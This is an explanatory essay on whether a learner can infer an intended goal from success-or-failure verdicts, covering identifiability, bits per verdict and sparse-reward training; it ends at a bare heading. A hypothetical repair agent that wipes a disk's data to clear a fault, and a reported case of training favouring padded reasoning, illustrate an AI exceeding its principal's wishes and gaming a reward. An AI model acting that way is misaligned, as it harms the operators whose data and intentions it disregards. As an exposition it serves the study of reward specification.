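# Identifying an intended problem from success-or-failure feedback

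## What does it mean to identify a problem from success and failure alone?

Identifying a problem from success-or-failure feedback means working out what someone wanted when the only evidence is whether each attempt succeeded. For example, a technician closes a repair ticket, and the customer either accepts it or reopens it without comment. A programming student uploads a solution, and the website shows "accepted" or "wrong answer". Both can improve with practice, but whether they can also work out what the customer or whoever set the exercise wanted is a separate question, parts of which have exact answers.

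Success-or-failure feedback is common in the training of AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program (the learner) tries things, receives numerical scores, and adjusts itself so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes a version for language models in which task-specific checkers score each response, mostly in mathematics and coding, and the score is often just 0 or 1. Its examples include DeepSeek-R1, a model known for step-by-step reasoning. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) mentions two kinds of checker: symbolic verifiers, which test a mathematical answer by formal rules, and unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. It also notes that a response can meet some requirements and miss others, and that a score of 0 does not show which ones it missed.

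### A broken server and 65,536 conditions

Each attempt produces an *outcome*, the state of affairs once the learner has finished. The *intended problem* is the condition that the person setting the task wants an outcome to satisfy. The learner's only feedback on each outcome is a *verdict*, either "resolved" or "unresolved". The *check* is whatever produces the verdict, such as a person or a program. The *outcome record* consists of all the outcomes so far and their verdicts.

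Now take a software agent that a company keeps on call for server breakdowns. Four yes-or-no features describe the state in which it leaves a server:

- F: the fault is gone (fault repaired)
- A: the alarm is silent
- D: the data are intact
- L: there is an entry in the log

Four features with two values each give 16 possible outcomes. The operator wants the fault repaired and the data intact, so the intended problem is "F and D". Four of the 16 outcomes satisfy her, because she doesn't care about the alarm or the log. The agent can observe all four features of any outcome it produces, but it doesn't know which outcomes she would accept.

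A *candidate problem* is a condition that the learner treats as possibly the intended one. If the agent assumes nothing about the operator, every way of sorting the 16 outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable is a candidate, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 candidates. Some are sensible guesses, such as "A" (she wants the noise to stop) or "F, A, D and L" (she wants everything). The candidates also include "any outcome will do" and "no outcome will do". Most of the 65,536 are scattered collections of outcomes that nobody would think to ask for.

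The number counts each condition once, however it is worded. "F and D" and "neither a remaining fault nor damaged data" accept the same 4 outcomes, so they are one candidate. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish wording from meaning for goals in general, borrowing from linguistics, where two sentences can differ in form but share a meaning. For example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" are nearly the same goal, though the second is easier to plan from. Verdicts on outcomes are evidence only about meaning, so they cannot favour one wording of "F and D" over another. Identifying what the operator wants does not require choosing between those wordings.

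### What one verdict does

Suppose the agent first tries only restarting the monitoring software. The alarm stops and the data are intact, but the fault remains and the log is empty. The verdict is "unresolved".

The verdict rules out every candidate that accepts this outcome, including "A", "D", "A and D" and "any outcome will do". The 65,536 candidates form 32,768 pairs whose members agree on the other 15 outcomes and differ only on this one. The verdict rules out exactly one member of each pair, so half the candidates remain. A verdict of "resolved" would also have left half, because it would have ruled out the other member of each pair.

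The survivors form the *consistent set*, which contains every candidate problem that agrees with all the verdicts in the outcome record. Machine-learning researchers call this the version space. A candidate is in the consistent set exactly when it accepts every recorded outcome with the verdict "resolved" and rejects every one with the verdict "unresolved".

The even split depends on the agent assuming nothing else. An agent that assumed the operator has a plain list of required features would start from only 16 candidates, one for each possible list. The same verdict would remove the 4 lists that contain neither F nor L and leave 12.

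Ruling out a candidate for good also requires a check that never errs. Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that sample data in ordinary statistics don't rule out a hypothesis just because they would be surprising under it, since they are still possible. The exception is data that could not occur if the hypothesis were true. Verdicts from a perfect check are data of this kind. If "A" were the operator's condition, a silent alarm could not have come back "unresolved", so that verdict rules out "A".

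For now, we assume the check in the repair example returns "resolved" exactly when F and D both hold. That is a strong assumption about real checks. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes an answer's true correctness from the reward the learner observes, because code can pass all the public unit tests and still be wrong.

### How far the elimination can go

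In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identifiability" for the limit of this process. He wanted to separate two difficulties in reasoning from data, having too few observations and a difficulty that persists even with infinitely many. To study the second, he imagined that the investigator already knows the full probability distribution behind the data, which is all that endless observation could supply, and asked what would still be undetermined. Manski adds that more data of the same kind won't help with whatever is still undetermined, and that the only remedies are stronger assumptions or data of a different kind. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes identification analysis, which is about what there is to learn from data, from statistical inference, which is about how to learn it.

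The definitions need little change to apply to verdicts. A problem is *identifiable* when unlimited verdicts would leave it as the only member of the consistent set. It is *partially identifiable* when they would rule out some candidates but leave more than one.

The repair agent can be in either position. If it can bring about all 16 outcomes, one verdict on each leaves "F and D" as the only candidate. Unlimited further attempts would add nothing, because the check is perfect and repeating an outcome only repeats its verdict. But if there is one outcome the agent can never bring about, two candidates remain however long it works, one that accepts the missing outcome and one that rejects it.

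Philosophers of science call this difficulty the underdetermination of theories by evidence. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces it to John Stuart Mill, who warned against accepting a hypothesis as probably true merely because it accounts for all the known phenomena, since a conflicting hypothesis sometimes accounts for them about as well. Manski disagrees with the many philosophers who consider this a minor worry, because people use research to make decisions, and two theories that fit the existing data equally well can support different actions. Likewise, fitting the whole record of verdicts is not enough to show that a condition is probably the intended one.

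### Rewards are not the same thing as the problem

Researchers in reinforcement learning mostly speak of rewards where this account has spoken of conditions. The standard vocabulary, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, has three parts. A *policy* is a rule that says how the learner acts in each situation, possibly with an element of chance. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, where a step consists of the state before, the action, and the state after. The *return* is the total reward over one attempt, with later rewards usually counting for less:

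G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ is the reward on the second, and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1.

One simple way to turn verdicts into rewards is to give a reward of 1 on the step that completes a resolved attempt and 0 on every other step. This is a *sparse reward*, zero almost everywhere, and it makes learning slow when successes are rare. Discounting also adds a preference for speed that the operator never expressed. With γ = 0.9, a repair that succeeds on its third step has a return of 0.81, and one that succeeds on its tenth step has a return of about 0.39, although the operator's verdict is "resolved" in both cases.

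The numbers are also arbitrary because rewarding success with 10 instead of 1 would rank all policies exactly as before. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of, say, 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the reward function expresses. More than one reward function can express the same preferences. So an engineer who finds the reward function in a trained system's code has learned how the designers scored its attempts, but not necessarily what they wanted from them.

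A large body of work on learning from failure gives the learner the goal from the start. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) defines goal attainment as an indicator that equals 1 when the state s is the goal state g and 0 otherwise. Because the learner knows g, it can score its own attempts. It can also relabel a failed attempt as a success at reaching the state where it ended up, and learn from that. The repair agent can also record where it ended up, but it doesn't know g, so it can't score its attempts without the operator's check.

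### Three things a learner might be after

The word "learning" covers several ambitions in this setting, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

- *Success* is getting "resolved" on the attempts that the check judges.
- *Prediction* is forecasting correctly which verdict a new attempt would receive.
- *Identification* is knowing which condition the person who set the task had in mind.

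The repair agent from earlier has one "unresolved" on its record. On its next attempt, it repairs the fault, silences the alarm, keeps the data intact and writes a log entry. The verdict is "resolved", and the agent follows the same routine every time from then on. If the routine works for a year, the agent could hardly do better as far as success goes.

After a year of repeats, though, its outcome record still contains only two different outcomes. The consistent set has 16,384 members, including "F and D", "F", and "L", the hypothesis that the operator cares only about paperwork. An agent that acted on any of these would have received the same verdicts with the same routine.

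Then a disk starts to fail, and the agent finds that it can clear the fault only by wiping the data. The resulting outcome (fault repaired, alarm silent, log written, data gone) is a success under 8,192 of the 16,384 remaining candidates, including "F" and "L", and a failure under the other 8,192, including "F and D". A year of unbroken success gives no evidence for either answer, so the agent can't predict whether wiping the data would count as success, and it hasn't identified the intended problem.

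Prediction and identification are harder to distinguish. If new attempts could end in any of the 16 outcomes, a learner that predicted every verdict would have identified the condition, because a condition is just a list of the outcomes it accepts. But if new attempts can reach only some of those outcomes, a learner may predict every verdict without identifying the condition. Suppose the alarm on some servers falls silent exactly when the fault is gone. Then "A and D" and "F and D" both predict every verdict the agent will ever receive, but the operator wants only one of them.

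Learning theory has separate formal treatments of these two goals. Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework, probably approximately correct learning, concerns prediction. The learner must, with high probability, settle on a rule that rarely errs on examples of the kind it learned from. In E. Mark Gold's model of identification in the limit, from the 1960s, the learner must find the right answer itself. It may make any finite number of wrong guesses but must then reach a correct one and keep to it. It need not be able to tell that it has done so. With a perfect check, the repair agent could tell, because it could see that its consistent set had shrunk to one member.

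Identification is the most demanding of the three, and many purposes don't require it. Skalse and Abate note that someone who wants a reward function only to compute the best policy can use any reward function with the same best policies as the true one. But if the purpose is to understand what a person wants, they say, the inferred preferences have to match the real ones as closely as possible. An operator whose disks never fail may have no reason to care which of 16,384 conditions the agent has adopted until the agent faces a choice that its record doesn't cover.

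### Verdicts compared with watching an expert

Another way to find out what someone wants is to watch a competent person do the job. Inverse reinforcement learning studies this formally, with an observer who sees a policy and tries to infer the reward function behind it. This inference is also ambiguous, since several reward functions can produce the same behaviour. But the observer learns from another agent's choices, while the repair agent learns from judgements of its own actions.

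Choices are evidence only when combined with a theory of how the chooser acts, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. The simplest such model assumes that the chooser always acts optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by giving every action some probability and better actions a higher one. Skalse and Abate consider all the standard models too simple to describe real people.

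Suppose a human engineer spends twenty minutes copying the disk before she works on the fault. If she is good at her job and dislikes delay, an observer can infer that the data probably matter without anyone losing a file, but if she copies disks out of habit, the copying suggests very little. An agent learning from success-or-failure verdicts doesn't need a theory of the engineer and only has to trust the check. However, the verdicts cover only outcomes the agent has brought about. If it has always left the data intact and makes no further assumptions, it must finish an attempt with the data damaged to get a verdict on whether keeping them intact was required.

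## How much can each verdict tell the learner?

The repair agent needed a verdict on all 16 outcomes to get from 65,536 candidates down to one, and it couldn't have saved attempts by choosing them more cleverly. A verdict has two possible values, so a run of k verdicts can come out in at most 2^k ways. For the agent to find the right candidate whatever the operator wants, each candidate must produce a different run. So 2^k must be at least N, the number of candidates. This means k must be at least log₂ N, the number of times N must be halved to reach 1, which is 16 for 65,536 candidates.

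A success-or-failure verdict supplies at most one *bit* of information on average, where one bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Identifying one of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits, so no method takes fewer than log₂ N attempts on average, though a learner can get lucky and finish sooner.

### When a verdict is worth a full bit

Many verdicts supply far less than one bit, because the information in an event depends on how surprising it is. If a learner assigns probability p to an event, learning that it happened supplies log₂(1/p) bits.

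Suppose the agent that started with 16 possible lists of required features considered them equally likely. Its first verdict, "unresolved", left 12 lists, so it provided log₂(16/12), or about 0.42 bits of information. A verdict of "resolved" would have left the other 4 and provided 2 bits. Before the attempt, the agent could therefore expect an average of ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits.

The same average for any probability of success p is the *binary entropy*:

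H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

It equals 1 when p is exactly one half, and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average, H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a success gives the learner ten bits of information, but the learner needs about a thousand attempts to get one. Each failure before then only confirms what the learner already expected. On average, the learner gains one bit every 88 attempts, approximately.

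Certain success is just as uninformative. H(1) is 0, so the repair agent's year of repeated successes supplied no bits at all.

### Twenty attempts or half a million

Now suppose a server has 20 on-off settings, and what the agent doesn't know is how the operator wants them set.

One kind of operator needs certain settings on and doesn't care about the rest. With 20 settings, there are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible lists of required settings. The agent can leave a different setting off in each attempt and turn on all the others. The verdict is "resolved" if the missing setting isn't on the list and "unresolved" if it is. Each verdict halves the consistent set, so 20 attempts identify the list.

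Another operator wants one exact combination of on and off. There are again 1,048,576 candidates, but each attempt now tests only one of them. The first verdict gives about 0.00002 bits. If the agent tries the combinations in random order, it will need about 524,000 attempts on average. Both searches yield 20 bits in total, but this one yields most of them in the final success.

This contrast is an old result in learning theory. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner that picks an item and asks whether it belongs to an unknown set. She called this a membership query and noted that the answer is one bit. Submitting an outcome for a verdict is a membership query about the set of outcomes the operator would accept.

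In Angluin's proof for the exact-combination case, the learner questions an adversary who hasn't settled on a target. The adversary answers "no" to each combination the learner tries and crosses it off a list of possible targets. Every combination still on the list fits all the answers so far, and each question removes at most one. So with n settings, a learner that must be certain needs 2^n − 1 questions in the worst case, which is 1,048,575 when n is 20. Angluin also shows that some stronger questions don't help here, including proposing a single combination as the whole answer.

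The same bound applies when the candidates have some successes in common. Suppose every candidate accepts the factory settings and exactly one other combination. The agent can then always succeed by restoring the factory settings, but those settings succeed under every candidate, so the success gives no information about the other combination.

Prediction, in the sense of Valiant's framework, requires far fewer examples; Angluin shows that the number of random examples needed grows only in proportion to n. When the examples almost never include the target, the learner can name any combination it hasn't yet seen fail and will rarely make a wrong prediction, because it will predict "unresolved" nearly every time, without knowing what the operator wanted.

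An informal blog experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, compared the two kinds of feedback in 60 training runs on memorising one value out of N. It reports that, as predicted, the number of episodes needed stayed roughly constant when the learner was shown the right value and grew in proportion to N when it was told only "right" or "wrong".

### Sparse reward as a shortage of information

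Searching for an exact combination is a small example of learning from sparse reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) measures sparsity by reward density, the share of possible steps that give more than the usual reward.

The information in a verdict, as measured by binary entropy, depends on how often whole attempts succeed, and that rate can fall even as reward density rises. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small map with 101 possible moves, of which 3 led to the exit and gave a reward. They then disabled up to four of the unrewarded moves. This raised the reward density, since the same 3 moves were now a larger share of the total, but an agent exploring at random reached the exit less often. A verdict at the end of each attempt would therefore have become less informative.

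### What a failure doesn't show

If the agent gets 19 of the 20 settings right for the operator who wants an exact combination, the verdict is "unresolved", the same as if all 20 were wrong. The verdict doesn't show how close the attempt came or which setting was wrong.

If the operator reported how many settings were correct, rather than just success or failure, the agent could change one setting at a time and see whether the count rose or fell. It would need about 20 attempts instead of half a million.

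Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, calculate how the detail in feedback affects the difficulty of finding a hidden sequence of L correct reasoning steps, with |S| options at each step. They measure difficulty by the "transfer eluder dimension", which is roughly the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier ones still leaves the reward for the next one uncertain. If the learner is told only whether the whole sequence is correct, their bound on this dimension grows as |S|^L. If the learner is also told the position of the first wrong step, the bound grows as |S| × L, and if the correction for that step is given too, it grows only as L. With a full demonstration, the bound is constant.

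With ten steps and four options for each, there are 4^10 possible sequences, which is 2^20 again. A learner that is told the position of its first mistake can fix the steps in order, making at most three wrong choices at each step, so it will fail at most 30 times. If it is also told the correct option, it will fail at most 10 times.

Training methods have to divide the credit or blame for a verdict among the steps. *VeriGraph* (2026) trained a model to analyse data and lay out its evidence as a graph. It reports that when the reward depended only on the final answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt received the same credit. Longer correct attempts therefore received more total reinforcement than shorter ones, so training could favour padded reasoning. Early on, many attempts also broke the required format and ended before their content was checked, so failure often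 had nothing to do with the quality of the analysis.

The timing of a reward also matters. In a cooperative game where agents had to cross laser beams to reach an exit, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for each agent's first crossing and delayed it by up to four steps. The number of rewards was the same for every delay, but the agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter.

### Information about the world and information about what was wanted

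Besides verdicts, the repair agent sees error messages and processes starting and stopping, and it may discover that restarting the monitoring software silences the alarm. The agent learns from these observations how servers work, but it can't use them to remove any candidate from the consistent set unless it assumes some connection between how servers work and what operators want.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, makes a similar distinction in *bits per sample*. An entrepreneur brings a lot of experience from her first company to her next one, but she learned most of it from what she observed while running the company, and very little from the single bit that records whether it succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) likewise argues that an agent's efficiency with data depends on what information it seeks, how it seeks it, and what it retains. However, the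 entrepreneur presumably knew all along that she wanted the company to succeed. If someone else had set her task without explaining it, her observations would have been much less informative about what that person wanted.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures information about the intended goal separately from other information. A designer has an intended reward function, and the agent constructs a substitute from what the designer communicates. If the message is k bits long, the substitute can contain at most k bits of information about the original. The paper argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically large number of these bits. A learner whose only evidence about the goal is success-or-failure verdicts gets at most one bit about it from each verdict, however much else it observes.

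A verdict carries at most one bit, and part of that may be about whether the agent's attempt worked rather than what the goal was. Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the operator wants a fault repaired or wants a log entry. It attempts the repair and leaves the log empty. If it can see that the repair worked, the verdict carries one bit, all about what the operator wants. If it can't see the result and gives the repair an even chance of having worked, the probability of "resolved" is ¼ and the verdict carries 0.81 bits. Only 0.31 of those are about what the operator wants, and the other 0.5 are about whether the repair worked. A verdict of failure then leaves the agent unsure whether it misunderstood the task or did it badly.

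### What happens when successes are rare

The shortage shows up in AI training runs, usually those that use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The system makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method compares each attempt's score with the group's average, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the system doesn't change. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that the same happens when every attempt succeeds, so the system learns less from a training set of 919 problems than the set's size suggests.

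Binary entropy is an upper limit on the information a learner can get from a verdict, and real methods may get much less. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a first serious run in which the reward was exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was beyond the model and every attempt failed. In principle, a learner that kept a list of candidates could have gained a little information from those failures by ruling some out, but GRPO used none of it.

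In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In one experiment, the reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. On mazes, the easier task, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle in which paths must join pairs of coloured dots and fill a grid, it rose from 2.4% to 2.5%, a difference of one puzzle in a test set of 1,000. When the researchers gave partial credit, for example for connected paths and filled squares, the success rate reached 7.9% on FlowFree and 72.2% on mazes, so partial credit brought no advantage where success was already common.

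Binary entropy explains only part of this gap. At the starting success rates, a verdict carried about 0.92 bits on a maze and 0.16 bits on a FlowFree puzzle. From that nearly sixfold difference, one would expect slow progress on FlowFree but not a complete stall. Zhu and colleagues attribute the stall to how rarely a group of 16 attempts at a puzzle contained a success. But if every FlowFree puzzle had been equally hard, about a third of the groups would have contained at least one. The successes were probably concentrated on a few easy puzzles, leaving most groups with none.

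In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied the extreme case with a small language model that had to find a path through a star-shaped network. When the network had ten branches of ten points each, the model never found a correct path under any of four training methods, including three that earlier researchers had designed to give credit for individual steps or to encourage varied attempts. All four methods worked on a version with three branches of three points each, where the model began with about 20% success.

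Two of the methods estimated the value of each step by continuing from it many times and counting successes. When all the continuations failed, every step scored zero, and verdicts that never vary can't show which steps are better. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried continuing with stronger models that succeeded fairly often. In some runs this gave scores that looked useful for more than half the steps, but the small model still didn't learn the task. They suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the one they were training.

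Mixing in easier problems worked only when the strategy for solving them carried over to the hard ones. When half the examples had five branches of five points, the model eventually solved the hard version. When the easier half had only two branches, the model got plenty of informative verdicts, but they were about the wrong strategy. It often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which was useless on problems with ten.

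### The debate over bits per episode

In 2025, several writers used this kind of reasoning to ask how much large AI models can learn from reinforcement learning. They compared it with pretraining, in which a model predicts existing text one token at a time and receives a correction for each token. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens before receiving one verdict.

*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the comparison to explain an engineering result. LoRA adapts a model by training a small set of added numbers instead of the whole network, and even its smallest version matched full training in the company's reinforcement learning experiments. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, and the smallest version had about 3 million adjustable numbers,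 more than enough to store them.

Each attempt provides an average of one bit only if half the attempts succeed. With a success rate of 90% throughout, the total would be about 150,000 bits. The argument relies only on an upper limit, so this correction strengthens it. The article's figure of 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained on 5.3 million attempts, is likewise an upper limit, and correcting it would also strengthen the argument.

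Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew a more pessimistic conclusion in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimated that a token of pretraining text supplies at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits by the end. By contrast, he estimated that a reasoning attempt of more than 10,000 tokens supplies less than 1 bit in total, and that the longest tasks could supply less than 1 bit per million tokens. He noted that a verdict supplies a full bit only when the success rate is 50%. He also warned that these figures are ceilings, that partial credit could raise them, and that some bits are more useful than others. He guessed that reinforcement learning would produce deep ability in the areas it trained but less of the breadth that came from pretraining.

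Patel wrote that if a model gives the right answer with probability p, showing it the answer supplies log₂(1/p) bits, while a verdict on its own guess supplies H(p) bits, where H is binary entropy. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 16.6 bits against 0.00018. He added that each tenfold improvement in success rate takes roughly the same amount of computing, so a model starting from scratch would spend most of its training at success rates where verdicts give it almost no information.

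Patel's comparison also wrongly implies that verdicts are more informative than answers whenever p is above one half. A learner that sees the right answer can tell whether its guess matched, so on average the answer contains at least as much information as the verdict. The error comes from comparing log₂(1/p), the surprise from one particular answer, with H(p), an average over both verdicts. It makes little difference at low success rates, where he draws his main conclusion.

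Some of the disagreement was about what the limit applies to. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) argues that the limit comes from giving one verdict per attempt, which is a design choice. If a system received a reward for every token, the available information could grow with the length of the attempt.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning supplies few bits, but observes that models often improve sharply within ten training steps. It argues that this happens because nearly everything in a verdict concerns the task, while most of what pretraining supplies is irrelevant to any particular task. A model that is already close to succeeding needs only a few relevant bits. The essay agrees with Patel that a model must first succeed reasonably often, and says that verdicts couldn't teach it a language from nothing.

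*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a few bits can be enough. The researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems while adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Learning from verdicts raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while learning from worked solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it to only 83%. The researchers reason that k attempts at a problem contain at most k × H(p) bits of relevant information, and that fresh attempts help to separate what affects the verdict from what doesn't.

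The number of bits is a poor guide to the size of an improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing the best of eight finished training runs introduces at most three bits of information about the check, and notes that even one bit can be enough to choose a perfect candidate over a poor one. The 208 bits in the mathematics experiment were enough only because the model could already solve most of the problems. Those bits also don't measure how much the model learned about what anyone wanted, since each problem came with a written question. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* sets that issue aside in a footnote, where it assumes that the reward is perfectly specified. Under that assumption, whatever helps a model score higher also helps it do what its designers intended. Without it, a model could use every bit in its verdicts to improve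 its score and still not work out which condition the designers had in mind.

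## Which problems can no success record tell apart?

Each verdict carries little information, but a learner can make up for that by collecting enough verdicts. Even an unlimited record from a check that never errs, however, would leave some uncertainty about what the operator wants.

### Agreement on every reachable outcome

A *reachable outcome* is one that the learner can produce in the setting where it receives verdicts. Two conditions are indistinguishable by verdicts exactly when they agree on every reachable outcome.

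To prove this, call the conditions P and Q, and suppose first that the same reachable outcomes satisfy both. The learner's first attempt ends in a reachable outcome, so it gets the same verdict whether the operator wants P or Q. The learner then chooses its second attempt in the same way in both cases, and that attempt also gets the same verdict. The same is true of every later attempt, so no strategy can produce a record that fits one condition and not the other. Now suppose that some reachable outcome satisfies only one of the conditions. The learner can produce that outcome, and the verdict on it rules out either P or Q.

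*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) calls hypotheses "observationally equivalent" when the observations can neither verify nor falsify any of them. It lists "indistinguishable" and "degenerate" as synonyms. Physicists use "degenerate" for states that share a measurement.

Once the learner has a verdict on every reachable outcome, the remaining candidates agree on those outcomes, but each unreachable outcome could still be acceptable or not. If the learner started with every possible condition as a candidate and u outcomes are unreachable, 2^u candidates remain.

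### Four outcomes out of sixteen

Suppose the repair agent moves to servers where it can't touch the monitoring software, so the alarm is silent exactly when the fault is gone. Each server also keeps a spare copy of its disk, so the data always survive. The agent can still choose whether to write a log entry.

Only 4 of the 16 outcomes can now occur. Either the fault is gone and the alarm is silent, or the fault remains and the alarm is sounding, each with or without a log entry. The operator wants "F and D", so she accepts the two outcomes in which the fault is gone and rejects the other two. The agent will never see the remaining 12 outcomes, so 2^12 = 4,096 conditions still fit her feedback.

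Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe this kind of limit in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They group together all the candidates that would generate identical data. Even with infinite data, a learner can only narrow the candidates down to one group. Here the 65,536 conditions form 16 groups of 4,096, and the four verdicts identify one group.

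The agent has therefore gained 4 of the 16 bits it needed. *SynAct* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, defines the "resolved fraction" as the share of the uncertainty about an agent's choice that the observed outcome removes. The same formula gives one quarter for the operator's condition, and further attempts on these servers won't increase that fraction.

Most of the 4,096 conditions are odd collections of outcomes, but some of them are reasonable things to want. If the agent assumes that the operator has a plain list of required features, 6 of the 16 possible lists fit the record. They differ on outcomes that never occur on these servers:

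| Required features | Fault gone, alarm silent, data lost | Fault present, alarm silent, data intact | Fault gone, alarm sounding, data intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | resolved | unresolved | resolved |
| A | resolved | resolved | unresolved |
| F and A | resolved | unresolved | unresolved |
| F and D | unresolved | unresolved | resolved |
| A and D | unresolved | resolved | unresolved |
| F, A and D | unresolved | unresolved | unresolved |

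An agent that adopted "A" and one that adopted "F" would both make no mistakes on the servers where they learned. On other servers, the first would accept a muted alarm on a broken server, and the second would wipe a disk to clear a fault.

The log entry never changed a verdict, but the agent has learned only that the entry makes no difference while the data survive. All four verdicts would also fit an operator who wants the fault gone and, if any data are lost, a log entry recording the loss.

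### Ambiguity that wider experience could remove

The agent can't separate "F" from "A" because the two features always occur together. Philosophers of mind have long debated a similar problem, in which natural selection takes the place of the check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. If those things are always flies in the frog's habitat, snapping at one is as adaptive as snapping at the other. Fodor concluded that the frog's evolutionary success can't determine whether its visual system has the function of detecting flies or small, dark, moving things.

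The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so hearts were selected for pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this doesn't settle the frog's case, because detecting small, dark, moving things and swallowing food both helped the frog survive.

Even where the reply works, it doesn't help the repair agent. The operator accepts an outcome because the fault is gone, not because the alarm is silent, and this makes "F and D" the intended problem. But the agent receives only the verdicts. To discover what causes them, it needs an outcome in which the fault is gone but the alarm still sounds, or the alarm is silent but the fault remains.

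Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu for which such a case would be easy to arrange. A mutation makes some of them enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise or some flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On ordinary mornings, seeking red and avoiding snorf lead to the same behaviour. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, Pietroski says, these kimu would eagerly go to it.

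Whether wider experience helps depends on why the features coincide. If they coincide only by accident, one exception, such as a server with a broken alarm, is enough to separate them. If they coincide because of a law of nature, as Fodor assumes having a heart and having a kidney do, wider experience will never reveal an animal with only one of them, but the two conditions would also never lead to different choices between real animals. Having three sides and having three angles coincide as a matter of logic for closed plane figures, so the two conditions accept the same figures and count as a single candidate.

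Machine-learning researchers call a dataset "underspecified" when several plausible hypotheses fit it equally well. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) notes that standard training then tends to rely on the most salient features, with no search for alternatives. The paper proposes training several predictors that all fit the known labels but give different answers on new cases, then choosing between them using labels for some of those cases. This works only if someone can supply the new labels.

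The requirement to keep the data intact is instead hidden because it is a side condition that was never violated. Taking risks wouldn't be enough to test it, because a dangerous repair that leaves the data intact only repeats an outcome the agent has already seen.

There are usually many such conditions. Suppose the agent also tracks whether customers' passwords stay private, which they always do. There are now 32 possible outcomes, but still only 4 are reachable, so the number of surviving conditions rises from 4,096 to 2^28, or about 268 million.

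Neither ignoring nor requiring every feature that never varies is a reliable general rule. Ruth Millikan's theory of mental content raises a similar question. Frogs need oxygen and gravity as well as food, so does a frog's brain state represent food in the presence of oxygen and gravity? Millikan excludes such stable background conditions because the content includes only things that vary with the brain state. That may be reasonable for frogs, but the repair agent would wrongly conclude from the same rule that the operator doesn't care about her data. The opposite rule, that everything present at every success is required, goes too far. Critics argue that even with stable conditions excluded, Millikan's theory makes the frog's brain state too specific, so that it represents food that is not infected, with no crow standing nearby, and so on.

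Other outcomes are missing because the learner can't bring them about. If the agent had no permission to repair faults on these servers, it could produce only the two outcomes in which the fault remains and the alarm is sounding. The feedback on both would be "unresolved", and 2^14 = 16,384 conditions would fit that feedback, including "F and D", "A", and "no outcome will do". The agent couldn't tell whether it had been given a task that only others could complete or one that nobody could.

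More detailed feedback wouldn't fix this. Skalse and colleagues prove that even if a learner receives the exact numerical return for every possible attempt, the rewards on unreachable steps could still be anything. They also point out that if a system is used where it can reach very different states from those it learned in, its behavior there will depend mostly on the built-in biases of its learning algorithm. Their results suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. For the repair agent, that would mean working on servers with faulty alarms, wider permissions or no spare disks, where some of the 12 missing outcomes can occur.

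### Ambiguity that remains after every outcome has a verdict

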